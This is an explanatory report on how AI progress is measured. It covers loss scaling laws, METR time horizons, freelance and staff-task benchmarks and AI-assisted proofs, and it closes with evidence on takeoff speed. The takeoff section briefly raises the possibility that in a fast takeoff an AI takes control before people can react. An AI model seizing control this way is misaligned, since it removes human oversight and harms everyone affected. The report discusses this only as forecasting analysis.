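loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

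Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so each row of this table represents a hundred times as much compute as the one above.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss above E | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 14 billion | 0.99 | 2.68 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.49 | 2.18 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.12 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.06 | 1.75 |

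The loss above E follows a power law, halving with every hundredfold increase in compute. The total loss falls by 19% with the first hundredfold increase but only 3% with the last, because by then most of it is E.

Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. The losses of much larger models have continued to follow the same kind of curve, with no bend at human level.

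Nobody can measure E directly. Researchers estimate it by fitting the formula to models they have trained and extending the curve to infinity, so small changes in the fit can noticeably change the estimate. When Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the DeepMind data in *Chinchilla Scaling*, they got E = 1.82 instead of 1.69. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, the loss above E would be 0.16 on their fit instead of 0.25. E also depends on the kind of text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

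### Why small falls in loss can matter

Most tokens are either easy to predict or largely a matter of chance, so the average loss can hide large improvements on the few that require understanding. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and a better model raises the probability it assigns to the correct token from 10% to 90%. Someone who needs the calculation would notice a huge difference. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022.

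Small errors also add up over long texts. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains that minimising loss is equivalent to maximising how long a model can pass for human. If a judge knows exactly how people write, the evidence per token that a model wrote a passage is roughly the model's loss above E. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge would need about 19 tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model in the table and about 74 from the 7-trillion-parameter one. The required length doubles each time the loss above E halves, even when the total loss barely changes.

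### The loss records of 2026

OpenAI has published losses for 13 models, all tested on the same set of its own code, which it kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives GPT-3.5 a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and says groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. It expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. These values aren't comparable with those in the table, because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

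A small fall in loss can change a lot. Liu had estimated that scaling up a GPT model until it could write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of world economic output. That estimate assumed progress through lower pretraining loss alone, but models began producing important mathematics at a tiny fraction of the cost.

Steady growth in compute with an unchanged method can't explain the roughly sevenfold speed-up that Cotra and Denain found in 2026, because under the scaling law each further increase in compute lowers the loss by less. OpenAI must have improved its methods, increased compute much faster than before, or both, unless the measurements are misleading.

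The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks two years of delayed progress arrived at once because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research to a large stock of unused compute. If so, the seven-fold figure exaggerates the lasting change. The loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the four years since late 2022, roughly twice the earlier rate and a third of the recent one. A burst of delayed progress should end once the backlog is used up, so losses from 2027 will help to test this explanation.

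The curve could also be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI says the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it wouldn't explain the faster fall in 2026.

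Critics also point out that recent models train on more code, which could make them look better on a code test than they are in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 publicly downloadable models on code, web pages and other text. The three losses were strongly correlated, which suggests that using code may not distort the comparison much.

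A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's data. Pachocki lists this among the problems with using loss as a shared safety limit, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). If the floor is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed nearly half of GPT-4's removable loss. At the rate in the table, that was equivalent to using about 80 times as much compute, counting better methods as extra compute. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall removed only a quarter and was equivalent to using about 6.5 times as much.

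Pretraining loss also does not measure gains from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

Ivanov estimated such gains by predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate for the best open models. The estimate may not apply to the leading companies' private models, or to a future in which pretraining loss has stopped falling and developers put all their effort into later stages of training.

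## Mathematics, software and research: measures without a top score

Some measures of AI have no maximum, such as how long a task a system can complete, how little compute it needs to match an expert, or whether it has solved a problem no one had solved before. Scores on these measures can keep improving after systems pass the best experts, but the measures are hard to build and easy to misread.

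### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating AI systems by their 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

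log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

Here α is higher for more able systems, and β is the drop in log-odds each time task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero.

Suppose the odds of success halve each time a task's length doubles. A system with a four-hour horizon would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The hours measure difficulty, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

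If β is the same for every system, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor, just as a fixed gain in Elo points multiplies the odds of beating any opponent by the same factor. Exponential growth in the horizon is therefore linear growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems, and its ability estimates, once rescaled, almost exactly reproduced METR's chart.

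GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR published its latest figures in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

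A longer horizon mostly means that fewer tasks are out of reach, because tasks of the same length evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. If the horizon measured reliability, with a long task being a chain of equal steps that all had to succeed, success on any one task would be a matter of chance. Six attempts at a task right at the horizon would then all end the same way only 3% of the time.

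### When the long tasks run out

A horizon has no maximum, but METR must estimate it from a limited set of tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had human completion times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 nearly exhausted the new set within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its estimated horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns on its page about the January set that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

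On the example curve, a system with a 40-hour horizon would complete 71% of 16-hour tasks, and one with an 80-hour horizon would complete 83%. If a test had 31 such tasks, the standard error of that 12-point difference would be about 11 points, so a doubling of the horizon could easily go unnoticed. Repeated attempts don't help much, because a system tends to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

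The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) used METR's earlier data to test how much errors in human times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

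The doubling time is more reliable because an error that stretches all the human times equally doesn't affect the growth rate. An error confined to the longest tasks would affect it. If the estimates for week-long tasks were twice the true times, the chart would show an extra doubling, or 3.6 months of progress. METR could also underestimate the times for the hardest tasks, because it averages only successful attempts and the strongest professionals may be the only ones who finish. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

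A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They warn that difficulty could also rise unusually slowly or quickly over some range of longer tasks.

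Human completion time may stop being a meaningful unit for long enough tasks, and Cotra wonders whether this happens at several weeks of work. A team can often divide a project of several months but can hardly divide a one-hour job, so length is a weaker measure of difficulty for the longer project. Tasks that nobody has completed also have no human completion time.

The chart also does not measure returns to compute. METR plots horizons against release dates, and newer models differ from older ones in training compute, methods and the amount of work they do per task. A steady trend could hide falling returns to compute if spending grew or methods improved fast enough to make up for them.

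### The same skills on everyday work

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and software can grade them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

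A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, far shorter than the working-week horizon on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability. Naam puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for comparable models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

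Some of this gap may come from tasks that are impossible as described, an objection Naam discusses. If a system's odds of success halve each time task length doubles, and its 50% horizon is eight hours, then its 80% horizon is two hours. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, its 50% horizon drops only to 5.6 hours, but its 80% horizon drops to 30 minutes. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, because it can't reach 80% success on tasks of any length.

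Another part of the difference may come from whose time is measured. METR times professionals who are new to each task, as a freelancer or new hire would be. If OpenAI's researchers judge a task's length by how long it would take them, a task they count as one hour may be several hours long on METR's scale.

Naam finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated one. A constant share of impossible tasks or a constant difference in working speed would shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. Growth may have been slower because researchers handed over harder tasks as the models improved, or because the models improved more at self-contained tasks than at ordinary work.

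### Research with less compute

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn, rates AI models on eight open-ended AI research tasks by how much compute their experiments need. The model designs and interprets the experiments, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so the model's own programming skill has little effect on the result.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so models would have matched those attempts roughly three and a half months earlier. The trend therefore extends only a little over one doubling beyond the human baseline, which is too short to show whether progress slows there.

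The 2.3 is a compute-equivalent gain measured against human researchers instead of an older system. It has no fixed maximum, but it will level off as models approach the minimum amount of experimenting that each research question needs. If answering a question takes one training run of a certain size, even a perfect researcher can't do it with less. A model could also save compute by already knowing the answer from a published paper, rather than by choosing experiments well.

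At least two of the 24 experts tried each task, and the baseline depends on how many did. If three experts try each task and their efficiency typically varies by a factor of two, the best of three would be about 1.8 times as efficient as the median expert, and the best of thirty about 4.1 times. A 2.3-fold lead over the best of three would then disappear against the best of thirty.

### Paid projects and staff work

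The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. That is an average of about 25 hours and $600 per project. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's.

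When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that gain came from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, nearly twice the roughly 21% scored by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, takes this result as proof that the model can handle work that AI previously could not.

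Unlike a time horizon, the index has a maximum. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in just over a year. If they keep growing at that rate, the best score will reach 90% around September 2027 and 95% before the end of that year.

The index will stop being informative at about 90%. Doubling the odds of success from today's 41% would add 17 points. Doubling them from 90% would add fewer than five, which is at the edge of statistical significance with 240 projects. Scores may flatten sooner if some briefs are faulty or the judges disagree about what counts as good work. Because matching a professional earns full credit, an agent that greatly exceeded professionals on every project would score the same as one that only just matched them.

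Epoch AI ran a harder comparison, testing models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holding them to the standard expected of employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

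The same model can match professionals on two-fifths of the freelance projects and on none of Epoch AI's tasks, possibly because a freelance project usually comes with a complete brief, whereas an employee is expected to know the context and decide what matters. The scoring also differs. A report can earn 82% of the marks for its individual parts and still be unusable because it leaves out the main finding.

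### Open problems and formal proofs

A proof of an open problem shows directly that a system has gone beyond what experts had achieved, and a computer can check it without a reference answer. AI produced several such proofs in the autumn of 2026, along with formal versions of proofs that people had already found. Most were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

| Result | What the developers reported | Human part |
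|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of agents, 11 days | One researcher directed the agents |
| Formal classification of finite simple groups | Dozens of agents, 24 days | Axiom Math's staff directed the agents |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Anthropic's model found the core algorithm on 16 October | None in finding that algorithm |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | A mathematician guided the approach until near the end |

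The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved for 167 years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together, it doesn't show what either would have managed alone.

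The length of a proof does not show how much effort it took. Five days after the first version, a new one appeared with 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a claim about returns to compute on 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. According to the hypothesis, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, so each doubling of compute adds at most a fixed number of variables to the largest solvable problem. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and a separate refutation by OpenAI's AI showed that the hypothesis is false. With a good enough algorithm, each doubling eventually adds more and more variables.

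If the running time were 2^√n, for example, a problem with 100 variables would take 2^10 steps and one with 400 would take 2^20. The algorithm may be slower than older ones on problems of practical size, because the theorem only describes how it behaves as problems become arbitrarily large. Still, many computer scientists had accepted this limit and used it to argue that other problems were hard, but their belief that a task has a ceiling is weaker evidence than a proof.

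Formalisation is closer to very fast skilled labour than to discovery, because people had already found the proofs. Axiom Math's agents worked through the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 15,000 pages, at roughly 600 pages a day. The company reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that the agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

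None of these results gives the return on an extra unit of compute. Converting the number of agents and days into compute requires knowing how much each agent used. Developers also announce the problems they solve, but calculating a success rate requires counting the failures too. The best evidence would come from a list of open problems chosen in advance, with several attempts at each using different amounts of compute.

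Even then, the answer would depend on what one counted. Suppose a system's chance of solving a problem in one attempt is 1 in 10 for an easy problem, 1 in 100 for a harder one, 1 in 1,000 for the next, and so on. On a single hard problem, doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles the chance of a solution until that chance becomes large. On the whole list, each tenfold increase in attempts solves only about one more problem. Returns on the same compute therefore look constant for the single problem and sharply diminishing for the list. If the later problems are much more important than the earlier ones, the value of the results could still grow as fast as the compute used.

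### Checking and test-time compute

As with candidate protein structures, extra attempts only help if there is a way to tell which ones succeeded. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of being correct, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct proof, which a proof checker will find. If there is no way to recognise a correct proof, one picked at random from the 100 still has only a 1% chance of being correct.

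Most research and office work lies between these extremes. Suppose a model writes two proposals and keeps the one it thinks is better. If it is right 60% of the time, as the best model was on TASTE's pairs of research proposals, it gets about a fifth of the benefit a perfect judge would get. A model that prefers its own output to better work might even do worse than choosing at random. Automatic checking also helps during training, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

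METR's new judgement tasks fit this pattern. In one, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a reliable trend.

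Few studies directly measure how success on open-ended work changes with test-time compute. On TASTE, only Claude Fable 5 consistently gained from more compute. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra therefore reached Sol's score at least 1.9 times as fast. But these figures compare two models, so they don't show how much either would gain from more time.

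Companies' spending suggests that they expect extra test-time compute to be worth the money. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. But Mowshowitz, discussing Anthropic's guide to choosing a model, advises that anyone considering the maximum effort setting should probably switch to a bigger model instead. That would make sense if a single model gains less and less from longer thinking.

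How easy work is to check explains only part of these results. People judge the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but scores still rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Agents failed three-quarters of the inference-code tasks at OpenAI, even though software can test much of that code.

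## What records of past progress imply about takeoff speed

Takeoff, the move from human-level AI to something far beyond it, has no agreed start or end point, so forecasters can use the word for different periods. A fast takeoff takes days, weeks or months, and a slow one takes years or decades. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, notes that fast and slow takeoffs require very different preparations, because in a fast takeoff an AI might take control before anyone could react.

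The idea of a very fast takeoff goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Nobody has yet observed a takeoff from start to finish, so much of the debate relies on the history of single fields such as chess.

### Exponential compute and steady gains

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with performance in five fields: computer chess from 1957 to 2019, computer Go since 1990, US temperature forecasting, protein structure prediction in the CASP contests, and oil exploration, where companies use computers to model underground rock from reflected seismic waves. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

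| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold compute | Variation explained | Gain, using changes only | Variation explained, using changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 | 24% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 0.21 | 37% |
| Protein structures | 5 | 6.7 GDT_TS points | 87% | 7.5 | 95% |
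| BP's offshore drilling | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 22 | 18% |

In every field, each tenfold increase in compute came with a roughly fixed gain. Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady progress needs exponentially growing compute, and that progress will slow if computing stops getting cheaper.

Some of these trends can't continue for long. The average error of three-day forecasts was 3.0°F in 2017. At this rate, nine more tenfold increases in compute would eliminate it, which is impossible because the atmosphere is chaotic. Drilling success rates also can't exceed 100%.

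The slopes also don't isolate the effect of compute, because algorithms improved over the same years. Suppose that faster computers and better software each add 20 points a year to a chess rating, and that compute grows tenfold every seven years. The rating then rises by 280 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but only 140 of those points come from compute. A regression on compute alone attributes all 280 to compute and still explains nearly all the variation.

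Thompson and colleagues support their claim that compute caused the improvements with evidence from outside the regressions. Before buying new machines, the US weather agency runs a forecasting model for longer than usual to see whether more compute would improve the forecast. Companies and governments have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems, presumably because they saw results. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show by how much. The researchers say that their estimate for compute implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

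They also ran a stricter test, shown in the last two columns of the table, of whether unusually large increases in compute came with unusually large improvements. This keeps two series from looking related merely because both rise over time. The gain for chess fell from 242 points to 93 and was barely distinguishable from zero. But the typical error in that test was about 1,770 points, nearly the gap between a beginner and the world champion, so the chess result is weak evidence either way. The test may also understate the effect of compute, since programmers need time to make use of new hardware. The Go result was much more robust.

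Controlled experiments are more informative. In chess, the fitted slope is about 73 Elo points per doubling of compute, within the range of 45 to 109 that Stockfish 9 gained when its thinking time doubled. This agreement doesn't show that compute was responsible for 88% of the progress, because hardware accounted for only 30–50% of the improvement between 2013 and 2021 when researchers ran old and new engines on equal terms.

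The protein estimate is the weakest. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 papers but could estimate compute for only five, two of which described AlphaFold systems that also introduced new methods. In a separate experiment, a network of volunteers' computers called Rosetta@home used the same method to calculate more candidate structures for each protein. The paper reports gains of 3% to 8% per tenfold increase in compute, but its regression coefficients are 0.003 to 0.008, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. If the coefficients are right, each tenfold increase added 0.3 to 0.8 GDT_TS points, less than an eighth of the 6.7 in the main analysis.

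For drilling, the researchers planned to study four oil companies but kept only BP. Two others had too little data, and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0% and 100%. BP's compute grew so steadily that the researchers can hardly separate the effect of compute from the effect of easy oil running out.

### Does steady progress rule out an explosion?

In January 2018, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy published a series of essays by the computer scientist Ed Felten on the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten rejects the idea that intelligence could grow so fast that it would become infinite at some date. In the next essay, he considers exponential growth. For more than 30 years, computers' chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both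 grew exponentially. Felten argues that if designing machines is like playing chess, each large increase in a machine's intelligence would make it only slightly better at designing its successor.

Felten expresses this as a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

dI/dt ∝ log I

Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, where T is time. Between year 10 and year 100 it would rise about twentyfold, compared with tenfold under linear growth. Intelligence would grow exponentially if its growth rate were proportional to its level. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design has sharply diminishing returns, as chess does, but doesn't claim to know.

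Readers objected that a fixed gain in Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, chess programs gained 37.6 points a year, so their odds of winning grew 24% a year. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds by four, so the odds grew roughly as the 0.6 power of compute. Measured in odds, chess and Go fit the kind of power law that economists often assume relates inputs to outputs, although Thompson and colleagues present their straight lines as an exception to it.

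Felten replied in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that the Elo scale is the natural one for chess. Chess officials adopted it long before this debate, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. One reader, Sami Liedes, answered that the results only rank players, so any numerical measure of their skill is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this was arguably true of chess, but thought other tasks had a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

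Error rates can suggest either a slowdown or a speedup, though, depending on how the change is measured. In the annual ImageNet contest, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012, and reached about 4.5% in 2015. Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points a year in the first period and 3.6 in the second, which looks like a slowdown. But the error rate fell by 26% a year in the first period and 34% in the second. In *Performance Trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) originally described progress in image recognition as slowing down, then withdrew the claim because the logarithm of the error rate had fallen roughly in a straight line.

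The choice of unit can also produce a meaningless number, such as a percentage change in Elo rating, because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Thompson and colleagues calculate that a tenfold increase in compute raises a program's Elo rating by about 12%, and compare this weak response with the return on ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. A gain of 242 points is 12% of a rating of 2,000. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating wouldn't change any predicted result, but the same gain would then be only 8%.

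Felten's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the straight line alone. It depends on how much faster a more capable machine improves its successor, which chess ratings don't measure because people designed the programs. For the same reason, exponential growth in the odds of winning at chess isn't evidence for the opposite view, that machines will improve themselves exponentially.

Felten also predicted that chess ratings would level off within a few years by any measure. Regan's research had put perfect play at around 3600, and the best programs were already near 3500. Eight years later, new versions of Stockfish were still gaining up to about 45 points each. A ceiling must exist, but the estimate of 3600 was probably too low.

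### How long programs took to cross the human range

A more direct way to estimate takeoff speed is to ask how long AI has taken to go from beginner to champion in the past. Katja Grace, who has collected many such records for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this progress is usually slow. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took about 49 years to go from roughly 800 Elo, a beginner's level, in 1957 to 2902, above any human rating, which the engine Rybka reached in 2006. In its summary, AI Impacts says that programs took another 11 years to reach their 2020 level, although the dates it uses, 2006 and 2020, are 14 years apart.

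| Task | Years from beginner to top human level | Further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 49 | At least 14 years |
| English draughts | About 38 | 13 years, ending in perfect play |
| Go | More than 30 | At least 3 years |
| StarCraft | About 21 | About 2 years |
| ImageNet | 3 | At least 5 years |

Chess programs' ratings rose at a similar rate within and above the human range, by about 43 points a year across the human range and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The early rating is an unsourced estimate, and later ones come from games between computers, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. Draughts programs, however, reached a limit above the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) counts perfect play in 2007 as the end of progress, but acknowledges that a program could still get better at beating imperfect players.

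The main reason AI crossed the human performance range on ImageNet quickly is probably that the range is narrow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median accuracy of 81% for five untrained people. Its expert baseline is 94.9%, the better score of two people who had learned many of the categories. The expert's odds of a correct answer were about 4.4 times those at the untrained median, which would be 256 points on the Elo scale. The range in chess, from beginner to world champion, is about 2,000 points. Image programs crossed their range at about 85 points a year, only twice the speed of chess programs, though the units aren't strictly comparable.

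Some people spend their lives competing at chess or Go, but nobody does that with image labelling. If thousands of people had trained for years to recognise ImageNet's categories, the best human score would presumably have been higher, and AI would have taken longer to cross the range of human performance.

Spending also affects the timing. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates beginner-level programs to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017. But in September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue did against Kasparov. A field can therefore progress slowly for decades and then jump when a rich company invests in it, especially if the company also has a better method.

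In an earlier essay, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) gives reasons why general AI might cross the human range faster than game programs did. Progress in games may have depended mostly on hardware, while progress in general AI may depend more on algorithms and training data. Human-like thinking might also benefit more from extra hardware than game programs do. Chess programs of the time gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while Grace very roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300.

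That estimate starts with brain size, which typically varies by about 10% between people, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one-third, so a doubling would raise intelligence by about two standard deviations, which Grace equates with some 300 Elo points. The calculation assumes that enlarging a brain would have the same effect as the differences between existing people, and it extends a pattern found in small differences to a very large one. Grace calls each of these correlations problematic.

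One reader of the essay raised another problem with using chess. A grandmaster differs from a beginner in both talent and thousands of hours of practice, so the time a program takes to go from beginner to grandmaster doesn't show how long general intelligence would take to rise from average to exceptional. A better test would give systems of different general ability the same training and compare the results.

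Language models come closer to such a comparison, since one general system takes many tests. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimates that on technical and scientific benchmarks, the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the field in 2025. It forecasts that models will reach the top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. Progress from average people to top performers would then take about five years, a tenth of the time chess took, though the chess figure starts from beginners.

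The human data behind these dates are sparse, and the result depends on who represents the top of the range. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* includes committees of experts, which are harder to beat than individuals.

HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports that Neil Thompson and Matthias Mertens studied thousands of tasks across the US economy and found that AI's abilities were rising smoothly. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts this with METR's evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in a few years. Both findings can be true, because an average over thousands of tasks rises smoothly if AI improves quickly on each task, but at different times.

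A smooth rise can also be fast. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech noted that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. By November, the best agent failed at 59% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Is the human range narrow?

Long crossing times seem to conflict with an influential argument for fast takeoff. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching. Yudkowsky argues that the difference between the two people seems enormous in everyday life, but their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement. A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. An AI that had slowly improved to the level of the "village idiot" might therefore pass Einstein very soon afterwards.

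Yudkowsky also thinks a mind could be much better at physics than Einstein. Human brains evolved for hunting and social argument, and multiplying two three-digit numbers takes their full effort. It would be surprising if they were close to the best possible design for physics.

However, similar brains may perform differently, and even a small gap in performance may take a lot of work to close. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's records. In his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he considers several ways to reconcile the argument and the records, with different implications for takeoff.

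Grace suggests that harmful mutations might explain why people with nearly the same brain design differ so much in ability. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. If this explanation is right, the spread of human ability is weak evidence of how fast AI will move through that range or beyond it. Alexander doubts that the explanation is enough, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the difference between that person and Einstein.

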